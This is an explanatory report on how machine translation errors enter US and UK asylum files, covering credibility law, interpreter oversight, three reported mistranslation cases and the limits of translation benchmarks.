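# Machine translation errors in asylum decisions as a failure of oversight

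## How language enters an asylum decision, and what oversight of it requires

Asylum is protection that a state gives to a person who has fled persecution in another country. The officials who decide on it often do not speak the applicant's language, so they rely on an interpreter, a translator, a relative of the applicant or, increasingly, software. *Machine translation* is the translation of text or speech by software, including translation apps and large language models such as ChatGPT. Both people and software make translation mistakes. A *critical error* is one that changes a fact or meaning that a decision could depend on, such as who fired a shot, or in which year. If nobody involved can read both the original and the translation, a critical error stays in the file and looks like something the applicant said.

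### What an applicant has to show

The legal test for asylum goes back to the 1951 Refugee Convention. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which interviews applicants who are not already in deportation proceedings, sets it out in the draft instructions to its *Application for Asylum and for Withholding of Removal* (2024). Applicants must prove that they have suffered persecution or have a well-founded fear of it, and that race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group is at least one central reason for it. The Home Office, the UK interior ministry, also places the burden of proof on the claimant in its guidance *Asylum interviews (accessible)* (2025), but it requires interviewers to help the claimant bring out the evidence.

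Documents seldom settle an asylum claim. People leave in a hurry, and militias don't issue official records of their threats. Durdiyeva (2026), in *Cultural, linguistic and procedural barriers to access to justice*, read 271 randomly sampled decisions of the Upper Tribunal, which hears second-stage immigration appeals in the UK. In one, the judge held that a lower judge could not have expected a man to obtain evidence about the gang that trafficked him as a child.

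That leaves the applicant's own account. ECRE, a European network of refugee organisations, describes credibility assessment as deciding which of the applicant's statements and other evidence can count when the official analyses the risk. The *credibility finding* is the decision-maker's conclusion on whether the account is believable, and it can decide the case. In the appeal covered by the Solicitors Journal's *KS v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the parties agreed on the man's identity, nationality and ethnicity, and the result depended on whether the judge believed the rest. The judge did not, and the reported reasons include the cause of fear recorded at his screening interview, the short first interview after a person claims asylum.

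Officials cannot visit the place an applicant describes, so they compare the account with country reports and documents. They also compare its successive versions with each other, on the theory that someone who lived through an event will keep its main points consistent, while someone who invented it may lose track. Two familiar objections are that trauma disturbs memory and that different questions draw out different details. Translation adds another. The comparison assumes that a difference between two versions came from the applicant, but the official reads the account in English, and each version may have been translated by a different person or program, so a sentence the applicant repeated exactly can appear in the file with two different wordings.

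Durdiyeva found this in appeals that involved no reported use of translation software. One man's statement said a mother had "beaten" her daughter, and the first judge drew an adverse inference from it. The Upper Tribunal judge found that the word need not mean a serious assault and that the lost nuance should not count against the applicant. Another man said he had been shot in the shoulder, but his doctor's notes recorded only a "traumatic injury", which he blamed on language barriers at the surgery. The first judge disbelieved him partly because of the notes. The Upper Tribunal set aside the whole decision because of how it handled credibility and expert evidence. Durdiyeva looked for patterns, so her study shows how such findings arise but not how often.

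### Interpreters and translators

An interpreter works with speech and a translator with writing, which matters for catching errors. An interpreter has to choose words almost instantly but can ask the speaker what he meant. A translator has time and a dictionary but may never meet the author, and the official who reads the translation sees only the finished text.

Human interpreters make mistakes too. In its training course *Interviewing Part VI* (2006), USCIS warned officers that an embarrassed interpreter may replace "rape" with "harm", and that a Spanish interpreter who does not know Guatemala may turn "civil patrol" into "military". Either could be a critical error. For *Asylum Interviews in the UK* (2026), UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, observed interviews and audited files in late 2024 and early 2025. It found interpreting problems in half of the interviews it observed, according to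 the summary reprinted in EIN's *UNHCR publishes audit of Home Office asylum interviews, calls for improvements*. Interpreters summarised answers instead of translating them in full, or started their own exchanges with the applicant.

### One claim, from form to appeal

A farmer from eastern Afghanistan who speaks Pashto, reads very little and knows no English might apply for asylum in the United States. His application begins with a form that USCIS returns unless the answers are in English, so his story is translated before any official sees it. A volunteer who helps him must sign the form and give a name, address and telephone number. An immediate relative need not, and if he works alone with an app, there is no preparer to name. He signs under penalty of perjury, and USCIS treats his signature as evidence that he is aware of the contents. If an app did the translating, possibly nobody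 has read both versions, because he cannot read the English and the agency never receives the Pashto.

USCIS also urges applicants to attach a written statement with events, dates and details that an official will later compare. As a safeguard, the British Home Office tells interviewers to ask whether the claimant has read and understood any written statement. If nobody has read it back to him in full in a language he understands, the interviewer should pause the interview and raise the matter with the claimant's adviser, even if the claimant has signed the statement. Reading back can work, as it did in the *KS* appeal, where the court's interpreter read the man's statement to him at the hearing and he adopted it after one amendment.

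Claimants next submit supporting evidence, such as a police report or a threatening letter. USCIS requires a full English translation of each document, with the translator's certificate that the translation is complete and accurate and that the translator is competent. The translator need not be a professional. LawHelpMN (2026), a Minnesota legal aid guide, says a bilingual friend or relative can do it if qualified. The Home Office does not require accreditation either, but its interviewers may ask claimants where a translation came from and how they know it is accurate, which is hard to answer if they cannot read it. The Home Office's *Interpreter code of conduct and guidance (accessible)* (2026) states that its interpreter panel does not translate documents that claimants wish to submit.

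At the interview the farmer finally meets an official. USCIS announced in *Affirmative Asylum Applicants Must Provide Interpreters Starting Sept. 13* (2023) that applicants who are not fluent in English must bring their own interpreter, and Settle In's *Interpretation Requirements for Affirmative Asylum Applicants* (2026) gives the same rule. The interpreter can be an adult friend fluent in both languages, but not the farmer's lawyer. The 2006 course describes a second interpreter, the monitor, who listens by telephone in many interviews, interrupts when a mistake changes the meaning, and comments on the quality at the end. The Asylumist (2024), an asylum lawyer's blog, describes the same arrangement. When there is a monitor, two people besides the applicant may understand both languages, more than at any other stage of his claim.

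An officer who speaks no Pashto can still notice signs of bad interpreting. USCIS listed several for its trainees: a long answer that comes back as a short one, a reply that does not fit the question, a name the officer heard but the interpreter left out, a private exchange between interpreter and applicant, and a confused face. A printed translation shows almost none of these signs. Rescheduling an interview because of bad interpreting may also have become harder. The Asylumist advises stopping and rescheduling if the interpreter is inadequate, but since 21 August 2026, USCIS has required applicants to establish exceptional circumstances before it will reschedule (*Asylum*, 2026).

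In the UK, the Home Office supplies the interpreter, requires verbatim interpreting, and forbids interpreters to use any form of AI during an assignment. It usually makes an audio recording of the interview and sends the claimant a transcript, within seven days where possible. The recording is more useful than the transcript for finding language errors because it includes the claimant's own words as well as the interpreter's English. Screening interviews have been handled less well; an earlier UNHCR audit, reported by the Jersey Evening Post, found that their records were often incomplete, inaccurate or unreliable, and that officials routinely left central parts of the interview to the interpreter.

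An official then decides the case from a file in English. If something in the file looks inconsistent, the official should in fairness ask the applicant about it before deciding, since he may be able to reply that he never used that word. Officials often don't ask. UNHCR found that 27 of the 60 British interviews in its sample ended with credibility issues unresolved, and in 17 of those cases the Home Office decided without a further interview. UNHCR also found refusals that rested on doubts nobody had raised with the applicant. Some applicants in the United States get no interview in which to correct errors, because USCIS now transfers some cases straight to immigration court, according to the advocacy group ASAP.

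An applicant who cannot read English needs help to understand a refusal letter written in it. If a friend or an app garbles the reasons, he may prepare an appeal against a finding the official never made. The interpreter at the appeal hearing translates speech and is not generally responsible for checking earlier translated documents against the originals. Durdiyeva found that applicants and their lawyers are often left to spot earlier errors, even when they have no means of detecting them. One first-tier judge accepted that an appellant was illiterate and spoke no English, then relied on his statement that he was happy with the interpreter. The Upper Tribunal judge doubted that the appellant could have known whether the English was right.

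### How software translates, and why it sounds sure

Current systems translate with neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that developers adjust by training on examples. A dedicated translation network trains on pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages. It cuts text into short pieces called tokens, converts the source sentence into numbers that reflect each token and its neighbours, and produces the translation one token at a time. Write x for the source sentence and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the tokens of the translation. At each step the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probability of a whole translation is the product of the steps:

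P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

The software outputs a sequence that scores well on this measure. A large language model such as ChatGPT uses the same kind of step, with the source sentence included in the text before the translation. The main difference is that it is trained mostly on ordinary writing, with far fewer matched translations.

Each factor in the formula depends on the source x and the words already produced. The dependence on earlier words makes the output fluent. Even when the network represents a source word poorly, the English so far makes some continuations much more likely than others, so the sentence comes out grammatical and plausible whether or not its meaning is right. The legal scholar Bhavya Johari similarly argues that AI tools that summarise asylum testimony produce coherent prose whether or not the source was coherent. When older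 translation software failed, it produced visibly mangled sentences, so readers knew to ask about them.

The page also doesn't usually show where the software came close to choosing a different translation. In Persian, the one-word sentence *raft* can mean "he went" or "she went", because the verb does not mark gender and the pronoun can be left out. English needs the pronoun. If the network gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.4 (invented numbers), the screen shows "He went", just as it would at 0.99. Pronouns were already a known problem in human interpreting, and USCIS gave its trainees this example: "He reported him, but he escaped before they caught him." A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, mentions a reported case in which an automated system changed an Afghan woman's "I" to "we".

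Printing the word probabilities would help only a little, because they measure how expected a word is given the training text, and asylum claims are full of unexpected events. A person can also ask a large language model to list the doubtful passages. The list may be useful, but the same process produces it and the translation, and the applicant has to know to ask. A conscientious interpreter points out doubtful passages unprompted, and USCIS instructs interpreters to speak up when they have not understood something or when a phrase can't be translated word for word into English.

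Machine translation quality depends heavily on the amount of training text. A *low-resource language* is one with little digital text to train models on, however many people speak it. Pashto has tens of millions of speakers and is still low-resource, as is Sorani Kurdish. The direction of translation makes this a greater problem for asylum files. A model translating Pashto into English has been trained on little Pashto but more English than any other language, so it can produce fluent English even when the translation is wrong. The Lowy Institute commentary relays a warning from Australia's accreditation body for translators and interpreters that output in low-resource languages may be incoherent, and that even fluent output can contain errors that non-speakers cannot detect. The warning is second-hand and includes no figures, but it is consistent with this imbalance in training text.

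### Explanation, contestation and human review

Lawyers and regulators tend to offer three remedies when software plays a part in an official decision. Each gets harder across a language gap.

*Explanation* means telling the applicant, in a language they understand, what the authority decided, why, and what part software played. The farmer needs to hear the two passages that clash read aloud in his own language, because he can't otherwise tell whether he said them. He also needs to know that a program produced one of them, or he will have no reason to suspect the wording. A well-reasoned letter in English does not meet this standard, and neither does the phrase "your account was inconsistent", even in perfect Pashto.

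*Contestation* is the applicant's practical ability to find an error in the record and have it corrected, before or after the decision. Johari notes that the UNHCR Executive Committee's minimum guarantees of 1977 include a competent interpreter and a right of appeal, but argues that the right of appeal is empty if neither the applicant nor the lawyer knows that an AI-made summary exists. The same argument applies to an undisclosed translation. Applicants also need the original words, on paper or in a recording, and someone who can compare them with the English. They need an official who will accept a correction, because a suspicious one may treat it as a change of story. They must also know that they can complain. In a British age dispute that Durdiyeva describes, a young man said the interpreter had not understood his Sudanese Arabic. The Home Office pointed to a form he had signed declaring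 that he understood the interpreter. He said he had not known he could object, and the judge dismissed the complaint as lacking substance.

*Human review* is a person's check of a software output before anyone relies on it, with the information and authority needed to reject it. Checking a translation's accuracy requires the original and someone who can read it. An official who reads only the English can check whether it makes sense, but fluent output nearly always does. That official is also exposed to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The American telephone monitor is close to a working model, although it checks a human interpreter. The monitor hears both languages and has a duty to interrupt, and the officer keeps the power to stop the interview.

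Human review of machine translations does not have to cover every page. Durdiyeva puts the backlog in the British immigration tribunals at over 80,000 cases and the average wait at 63 weeks, and there would be little point in using software if a bilingual person had to recheck everything. But an official who is about to disbelieve someone because of a particular sentence can have that sentence checked against the original. A person who knows both languages can do this in a few minutes, provided somebody kept the original.

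The test for any suspected mistranslation is who could have noticed the error in time to matter, and with what information. Listing a reviewer on a form doesn't show that anyone could have noticed it if that reviewer reads only one language. Even an error that someone does notice may be found too late. If a friend catches a wrong date before filing, the farmer only has to replace a page, but if it is caught on appeal, it has already become a reason to disbelieve him.

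## Three US asylum seekers whose papers were machine-translated

Journalists and law reviews that discuss machine translation in American asylum cases repeatedly cite the same three people: an Afghan woman whose statement contradicted her interviews, a woman whose father had abused her, and a Brazilian man in immigration detention. All three became known through Respond Crisis Translation, a collective of more than 2,500 translators who work with migrants and refugees. The published accounts give no docket numbers, and nobody outside the collective has checked them against a court file. They are still detailed enough to trace an error from the software to the decision and to ask who could have stopped it.

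### "I" becomes "we"

Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) reports a case described by Uma Mirkhail, who works for the collective and specialises in Afghan languages. In 2020 Mirkhail was helping a Pashto-speaking refugee whose asylum claim a US court had already denied. The refugee had said in her interviews that she went through one particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to place other people there with her, and the judge rejected the claim because of the discrepancy. Mirkhail went over the documents and found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" in the statement to "we".

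Nobody has published the Pashto sentence, so these examples only illustrate the grammar. A Pashto verb usually has an ending that shows its subject. "I went" is *lāṛəm* and "we went" is *lāṛu*, and in Pashto script the two words differ only in their last letter. Speakers can leave out the pronoun because the ending already identifies the subject, so that last letter may be the only sign that a woman was travelling alone.

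Past-tense sentences with an object are harder. "I closed the door" is *darwāza me wətaṛəla*, and "we closed the door" is *darwāza mo wətaṛəla*. The verb agrees with "door", a feminine noun, so it stays the same whoever closed it. Only the short word *me* or *mo* shows who acted. Here too, "I" and "we" differ by one letter, and *mo* can also mean plural "you".

A translation network can lose that letter in several ways. The software may split the ending into a separate token, which a network that has seen little Pashto may represent poorly as numbers. The English sentence still needs a pronoun, and "we" is likely in an account of a family's flight. A typing mistake or a badly scanned page would have the same effect. None of the reports explains which of these happened.

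The Pashto forms above distinguish "I" from "we", unlike the Persian *raft*, which doesn't show whether the subject is "he" or "she". Anyone who could read the woman's original statement could probably have settled the question in a minute. Someone who read only the English had no way to tell, because "we hid until morning" is as natural as "I hid until morning". The woman could have caught the mistake if someone had read the English back to her in Pashto, but the reports don't mention whether anyone did.

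### Why a small contradiction can be enough

Before 2005, the "heart of the matter" rule might have given her some protection. As the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, described it in *Jabri v. Holder*, a judge could not disbelieve an applicant because of inconsistencies that were not central to the claim. Congress replaced it with the REAL ID Act, which governs applications filed on or after 11 May 2005.

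Under 8 U.S.C. 1158(b)(1)(B)(iii), a judge who has considered "the totality of the circumstances, and all relevant factors" may base a credibility finding on the consistency between an applicant's written and oral statements. The judge may do so whether or not a mismatch "goes to the heart of the applicant's claim", as the statute is quoted in a court decision published on the legal website FindLaw.

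Judges use this freedom. In *Serra*, an Eleventh Circuit case from 2023, the immigration judge cited two inconsistencies, about when the applicant passed a kidney stone and how many countries he had crossed. In *Ahmmed*, a Third Circuit case, the immigration judge relied on five inconsistencies and two omissions. None directly concerned the three episodes of political violence that the man said he had suffered in Bangladesh, although the appeals court said many related to central aspects of his application. Judge Ambro wrote for the same court in another case that the outcomes of deportation proceedings "sometimes turn on minutiae".

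A sensible argument for the rule is that someone who invents a claim will rehearse the attack but may neglect the bus journey before it, so a judge limited to the central events would miss the most revealing mistakes. But translation errors are not concentrated in the details a liar neglects, and the more sentences a judge may use, the more of these errors can count against an honest person.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose a statement has 200 sentences, of which 20 describe the persecution itself, and the software changes a fact in one sentence out of every 100, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such error is:

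- in the 20 central sentences, 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent
- in all 200 sentences, 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent

The second number overstates the danger to any one applicant, because real errors cluster and many would not contradict anything else in the file. But most of these errors would not have counted under the old rule.

The Act has limits. The Ninth Circuit (2015), whose territory includes California, allows a judge to consider any inconsistency but requires the judge to weigh it with all the other circumstances, and an inconsistency central to the claim carries more weight than a peripheral one. In the decision on FindLaw, the court held that an applicant's interview notes did not support the conclusions the agency had drawn from them, even if the agency was entitled to use them. A mistranslation is surely a relevant circumstance, but an applicant can raise it only if she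 knows that the English version of her statement contains the word "we".

The courts have also dropped at least one older safeguard against unreliable interview records. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, used to require officials to assess a border interview against a list of factors before relying on it. In *Singh v. Bondi*, a man argued that the agency had disbelieved him solely because his testimony differed from his border interview, without applying those factors. The court agreed with the immigration appeals board that the REAL ID Act had displaced the requirement. Judges there can still consider how reliable a border interview was, but they no longer have to apply the listed factors.

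### "Mi jefe"

A woman fleeing domestic violence wrote or spoke of abuse by *mi jefe*, meaning her father. The phrase usually means "my boss", but in Mexico and some other places it can also mean "my dad". The software translated it as "my boss", and the authorities at first denied her asylum. The first-hand source is Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions*, a short post about what the organisation had told the newspaper. The former Texas appeals judge John Browning retells the case from the Guardian's article. Neither account includes the woman's country, the year, or the judge's reasons.

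The software probably worked as intended. In the Spanish text used to train such systems, *mi jefe* usually does mean a boss, so "my boss" is the more probable translation unless something nearby points to a family. A tool that translates one sentence at a time may never use the line about her mother three sentences earlier. Spanish has more digital text than almost any other language, but the extra text did not help her because it mostly uses the phrase in the same sense.

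The mistake could have hurt her claim in two ways. If she had called the man her father in an interview, the file now contained a contradiction, which the REAL ID Act allowed a judge to use against her. Or the official may have believed her account and refused her anyway. She still had to connect the violence to one of the grounds in the legal test, such as membership in a particular social group. Lawyers can argue that a father's violence has to do with the victim's place in the family, but an employer's violence looks much more like ordinary crime. The decision would then contain no credibility finding, and nobody looking for suspicious contradictions would have found the error.

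Human interpreters make this kind of mistake too, as with the "civil patrol" that became "military" in the USCIS training course, and an interpreter from Madrid might well take *mi jefe* to mean "my boss". But an interpreter in the room could have asked the woman whom she worked for, and she would have corrected the misunderstanding in one sentence. Back-translation, which means translating the English back into the original language to look for differences, would probably have missed the error, because "my boss" translates back to *mi jefe*, exactly what she had said.

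Software can also do harm by failing to work. Ariel Koren, who founded Respond Crisis Translation and once worked for Google Translate, told Context, a Thomson Reuters Foundation news site, about lawyers who missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse. Their translation app kept breaking down until they ran out of time. Koren did not say whether this was the same woman.

### Carlos's form

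Carlos (a pseudonym) fled gang violence in Brazil and spent six months in a detention centre in Calexico, California. According to Browning (2025), in *The Automation of Deportation?*, he left Brazil after seeing his son murdered. He spoke Brazilian Portuguese, could not read, and for months could not talk to officials or other detainees. He told Context that the language was the worst part for him.

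His asylum form had to be in English. He dictated it into a tablet's voice recorder, used with a machine translation app. The resulting form gave the wrong names for his city and state. His city was Belo Horizonte, one of the largest in Brazil, which the software translated literally as "beautiful horizon". Where he had to describe the harm he had suffered, the form read "YES THE GANGUE DO BURACAO TO SHOOT DEAD MY SON", followed by a statement that he was slapped "IN THE POLICE".

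A Portuguese speaker can work out part of this. *Gangue* means gang, *do* means "of the", and *Buracão*, literally "big hole", is probably the name of a place or of the gang itself. The software left the Portuguese phrase in the middle of an English sentence, where "do" looks like an English verb. The part about the police is harder to work out. He might have meant that officers hit him, or that somebody else hit him at the station. The difference could matter a good deal in an asylum claim, because the applicant has to show either that the state persecuted him or that it could not or would not protect him.

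Dictation adds another possible source of error, because the software has to turn sounds into Portuguese words before it can translate them. Browning reports that the tool failed to understand Carlos's regional dialect, which would have introduced errors into the text before translation began. If the software wrote *belo horizonte* without capitals, the city's name would also have looked like an ordinary phrase.

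Any English speaker could see that something had gone badly wrong on this form, unlike in the two women's papers, yet it went to the court uncorrected. An attentive clerk or judge could have sent it back, but correcting it required someone who spoke Portuguese and could ask Carlos what he had said.

Samara Zuza, a translator with the collective, eventually became that person. She told Context that the application was "full of insane mistakes", with whole sentences reversed, and that she thinks the errors caused the court to reject the first attempts to get him released. He got out in May 2020, after the two began working together. The timing fits her explanation but does not prove it, because the authorities and federal courts were releasing some immigration detainees over COVID-19 in the same months, and the accounts of his case do not give the reasons for any of the decisions. Those accounts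 also concern his release, not a refusal of asylum. When Context spoke to him, he was 49, lived in Massachusetts and was applying for US residency.

The accounts disagree about who operated the tool. Context says Carlos relied on the tablet himself. Browning, who draws on the Guardian, writes that well-meaning staff who spoke only Spanish and English used the tool to try to understand him. Both may be partly true, since someone presumably gave him the tablet and someone who could read presumably filled in the form. If staff prepared the form, a named preparer should have signed it under the filing rules described earlier, and the court could have questioned that person.

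He was not necessarily wrong to use the app. For a detained person who cannot write English and has no interpreter, the practical alternative to a bad machine translation may be an empty form. The ACLU of Florida writes that immigration judges have ordered detained people returned to the countries they fled simply because they could not fill out the form in English. Becker's *Deportation by Language* (2026) opens with an imagined speaker of K'iche', a Mayan language, whom border officials press to continue in Spanish and who then waits many months in detention for an interpreter.

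### What a translator certifies

In American immigration courts, a competent person is supposed to sign for every translation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Translation of documents* (1994) requires anyone who submits a foreign-language document to attach an English translation and a signed certification. The translator must certify that they are competent and that the translation is "true and accurate" to the best of their abilities. The USCIS rule is much the same. According to MIT's *Translations*, a guide for the university's international members, it lets applicants translate a document themselves but not certify their own work.

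Translators certify their own competence and accuracy, and no one checks these claims. The rule does not require an examination, a professional licence or a second reader, so a weak translator can honestly sign that a poor translation is accurate to the best of his abilities. Its text dates from 1994 and does not mention software, so a person may run a document through an app and sign for the output. The signature reflects a real human review only if that person reads both languages and compares the two versions. Someone who reads only English would be falsely claiming to be competent, but the page would look the same to the judge.

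The certification rule also covers only foreign-language documents. Carlos spoke rather than wrote, and the first written version that the court received was in English, so the rule did not apply to his form even though a machine had translated every sentence on it. The recording on the tablet was the closest thing to an original, and no account mentions that anyone kept it.

It is less clear whether the Afghan woman's statement, which Respond Crisis Translation calls an affidavit, needed a certified translation. If she wrote it in Pashto and somebody filed a translation, a certifier should have signed it, and that person either did not compare the pronouns or could not. If she or a helper used an app to put her words straight into English, there may have been no Pashto document to certify. The published accounts do not name a certifier. In the *mi jefe* case, a bilingual person who knew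 only the dictionary meaning could have certified "my boss" in good faith.

The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR) runs the immigration courts. A footnote in its *Language Access in Immigration Court* (2023) described services such as Google Translate as "not sufficiently accurate" for official documents or for statements made under penalty of perjury, and told judges not to advise people to use them. The instruction applied only to judges. An applicant, a volunteer or a guard could still use an app, and the court had no procedure for detecting the resulting translations.

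Other parts of the memo would have helped someone like Carlos more. EOIR told judges who handle detained people's cases to find out what translation help the detention centre's library offered, and to consider it when setting deadlines. EOIR withdrew the whole memo in February 2025. In EOIR's *Cancellation of Director’s Memorandum 23-02* (2025), the acting director, Sirce Owen, objected above all to judges gathering facts about libraries outside court and to pressure on them to extend deadlines. Owen called the memo's tone "paternalistic and patronizing" but did not dispute the footnote about Google Translate. The certification rule was still in force, unchanged, in June 2026.

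Outside translators caught the errors that the official checks had missed, after the first refusals. They needed no special technique. Mirkhail had the documents and could read the language, Zuza could talk to Carlos, and whoever worked on the *mi jefe* case had to know that the phrase can mean a father. Any of them could have done the same work before anyone filed the papers.

### How far to trust these accounts

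The pronoun case is the most famous of the three, but accounts of it differ. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), a translator whose identity the programme concealed describes what sounds like the same error, but says it was recent and occurred in a translation from Dari, the form of Persian spoken in Afghanistan. Guirguis, a law student, writes in *Immigrants vs. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the refugee herself used the tool, but the article's only source for the case, Rest of World, did not report that.

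| Account | Language | Date of the case | Who used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of World | Pashto | 2020 | Not stated |
| PBS News Hour | Dari | "Recent" in May 2023 | Not stated |
| Respond Crisis Translation | Not stated | Not stated | The government, by implication |
| Guirguis | Not stated | Not stated | The refugee |

Another post, Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, mentions at least one Afghan whose claim failed "in the past year". There may have been two women, one who spoke Pashto and one who spoke Dari. The error is possible in both languages, since "I went" and "we went" (*raftam* and *raftem* in Dari) also differ by one letter in Persian script. Or there may have been one woman, and people retelling her story from memory got the language or the year wrong. A docket number would show whether the accounts describe the same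 case.

It also matters who used the tool. If the government translated her statement, it created the contradiction that it then held against her, and it owed her an explanation of what the software had done. If she or a volunteer used a free app, the complaint is that nobody warned her or checked the translation. Koren told the Guardian that the government "will frequently weaponize small language technicalities" to justify deportations, and her organisation's post presents the errors as the government's own. The reports on these three cases contain no evidence establishing that they were.

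Repetition has made the evidence look stronger than it is. Browning retells all three cases in a law review, entirely from press reports. Guirguis mentions the pronoun case while discussing Asylum Text Analytics, a USCIS program that looks for copied passages in applications, although the case had nothing to do with that program. OECD's *AI Translation Errors Jeopardize US Asylum Cases*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists five articles from September 2023, but they appear to be reprints of the single Context story. There are a dozen sources in all, but nearly all of them got their information, directly or indirectly, from people at one organisation.

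Respond Crisis Translation has an interest in the matter. It pays human translators and does not use machine translation, and its policy director and the anonymous translator on PBS both spoke about translators' livelihoods. In *Respond in Reuters’ Context*, it tells readers that it is "driving news coverage" and asks them for money. Its figures can also be imprecise. One post credits it with helping 188 Afghans win asylum since January 2023, and another says over 180 won "in the past month alone". Both could be true, but a reader would need a list of the cases to check.

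None of this makes the cases unlikely. Translation software commonly makes errors like these, and people who repair damaged files for a living are the most likely to find them. The docket numbers may be missing because US regulations keep asylum applications confidential and most immigration judges' decisions go unpublished. Multilingual Connections, a company near Chicago that itself uses machine translation with a human involved, told Context that it had tested software on extracts from law enforcement interviews and that much of the output was nonsense. That supports the general danger but cannot confirm what happened to Carlos or to either woman.

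It is unclear whether translators from the collective "won" these cases. The accounts show that Carlos was released from detention, but his immigration status was still unsettled more than three years later. The only evidence that the two women eventually succeeded is the organisation's own statement, which gives no date or decision.

### The 40 per cent estimate

Much of this coverage cites a figure of 40 per cent, but with two different meanings. Muhammed Yaseen, who works on the collective's Afghan team, told Rest of World that if people relied on machines, he would expect at least 40 per cent of decisions on refugees' asylum applications to be incorrect. This was a forecast about a hypothetical situation. Five months later, Koren told Context that one of the group's translators had estimated that 40 per cent of the Afghan asylum cases he had already worked on had run into problems because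 of machine translation. The translator may well be Yaseen, with his remark altered in the retelling.

A "problem" might be a misspelled town name that a translator fixes in ten minutes, while an incorrect decision can send someone back to the people they fled. Forty per cent of cases could have problems without any of the decisions being wrong. Browning repeats the version about past cases, and the organisation repeats the forecast in its own post.

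Even the more modest version is weak evidence about Afghan applicants in general, because people go to crisis translators when something has gone wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 Afghans apply and software damages 50 of their applications. If 40 of those 50 people go to one translator, along with 60 others whose papers have no such damage, he will find damage in 40 per cent of his cases, although the true rate is 5 per cent. Yaseen gave no count and no list of errors, so his number is best read as one experienced man's impression that the tools were bad. His specific complaints are more useful. He said the tools he had tried could not translate certain words for relatives in Dari dialects. They also failed on military ranks, which may be essential to the claim of a former soldier who fought alongside the Americans.

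### Google's reply

Asked about machine translation in asylum cases, a Google spokesperson told Context that Google Translate was free and underwent strict quality controls, and that training and testing ensured that each of its 133 languages "meets a high standard for translation quality". OpenAI declined to comment but referred to its policies, which barred using its products for high-risk government decisions, including those on migration and asylum.

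No account identifies the product that made the mistakes in these three cases, so Google could hardly have been answering for them in particular. Google also gave no error rate for Pashto or any other language. The company had been more cautious elsewhere. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Google advises users that the service is not "intended to replace human translators". The two statements are compatible, because a tool can be good enough for a menu or a news article and still be unfit for a sworn statement in which one pronoun may decide the outcome. EOIR had made that distinction three months before Google replied.

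OpenAI's policy is not relevant to the 2020 cases, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Translation software has improved a great deal since then. These cases show how an error gets through an asylum procedure, but they are poor evidence of how often today's systems would make the same errors.

### Later cases and the missing court record

Newer reports are better documented but describe different failures. CalMatters (2025) covers a deaf Mongolian man detained in California. In a complaint against the Department of Homeland Security, his lawyers allege that border agents refused to accept a letter, written in Mongolian and translated into English, that explained his disability and his wish to seek asylum. According to the report, agents interviewed him without a sign language interpreter and tried to use Google Translate. Respond Crisis Translation's *Unlawful arrest of Chinese asylum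 seeker forced to rely on Google Translate* describes a San Francisco immigration judge using a machine translator to tell a Mandarin speaker that he was about to be arrested. In both reports the software was used in place of an interpreter, and neither describes a mistranslated statement that led a judge to disbelieve someone.

People can do an applicant the same harm. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in 2025 on a detained speaker of a Mayan language who won his release but still had what his lawyer called a "terrible asylum application that will follow him". In *Mbueno-Vita*, the Ninth Circuit reversed a credibility finding because the judge had disregarded translation difficulties at the hearing. Nothing in that case suggests software was involved either, but the ruling shows that a federal court will sometimes undo a finding that rests on bad translation if the difficulties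 appear in the record.

The accounts of Carlos and the two women don't mention an expert language declaration, a sworn statement in which a bilingual specialist puts the original beside the translation and explains the difference. For the Afghan woman, the declaration would need to quote the Pashto verb, the tool's output and the English that reached the court. With the interview notes and the passage in which the judge relied on "we", it would fill perhaps three pages. Mirkhail evidently saw enough to write most of it, and if she or a colleague wrote one, it is probably still in the woman's file.

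## How reliable AI translation is in the languages of asylum seekers

Only systematic tests can show how often software makes errors like the pronoun and *mi jefe* ones. In an ideal test, current models would translate real asylum statements from Pashto or Tigrinya into English, and bilingual experts would count the facts that the translations changed. The tests from 2025 and 2026 fall short of this. The most careful ones cover languages such as Czech and Japanese, while those that cover asylum seekers' languages are small or use notices, encyclopedia articles and exam questions instead of testimony. Most also test translation out of English, which an authority needs for a refusal letter, while an applicant's statement has to be translated into English.

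### How researchers score a translation

The cheapest way to score a translation is with an automatic metric, which compares the software's output with a *reference*, a person's translation of the same text. BLEU, the best-known metric, counts the words and short phrases that the two share. If the reference is "I hid in the cellar until morning", the output "We hid in the cellar until morning" shares six of its seven words. "I stayed in the basement till dawn" shares only three and would score much lower, even though the first output wrongly changes "I" to "We".

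Newer metrics such as xCOMET and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human raters' scores. They handle synonyms better than older metrics do, but they have become less useful as translation models have improved. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper by developers at the AI company Cohere, reports that these two metrics no longer correlate well with human judgement. The developers instead had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rate meaning and fluency separately, and averaged the two ratings. A fluent sentence about the wrong person still gets full marks for fluency under this method, which raises its average.

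Developers can also train a model to do well on a metric without translating better. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 translation systems in a large public comparison run by WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Automatic metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every language pair but one, while human raters generally preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers suspect the rankings differed because Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it using similar metrics. In Egyptian Arabic, the metrics ranked it first, but human raters gave it 3.2 points out of 100.

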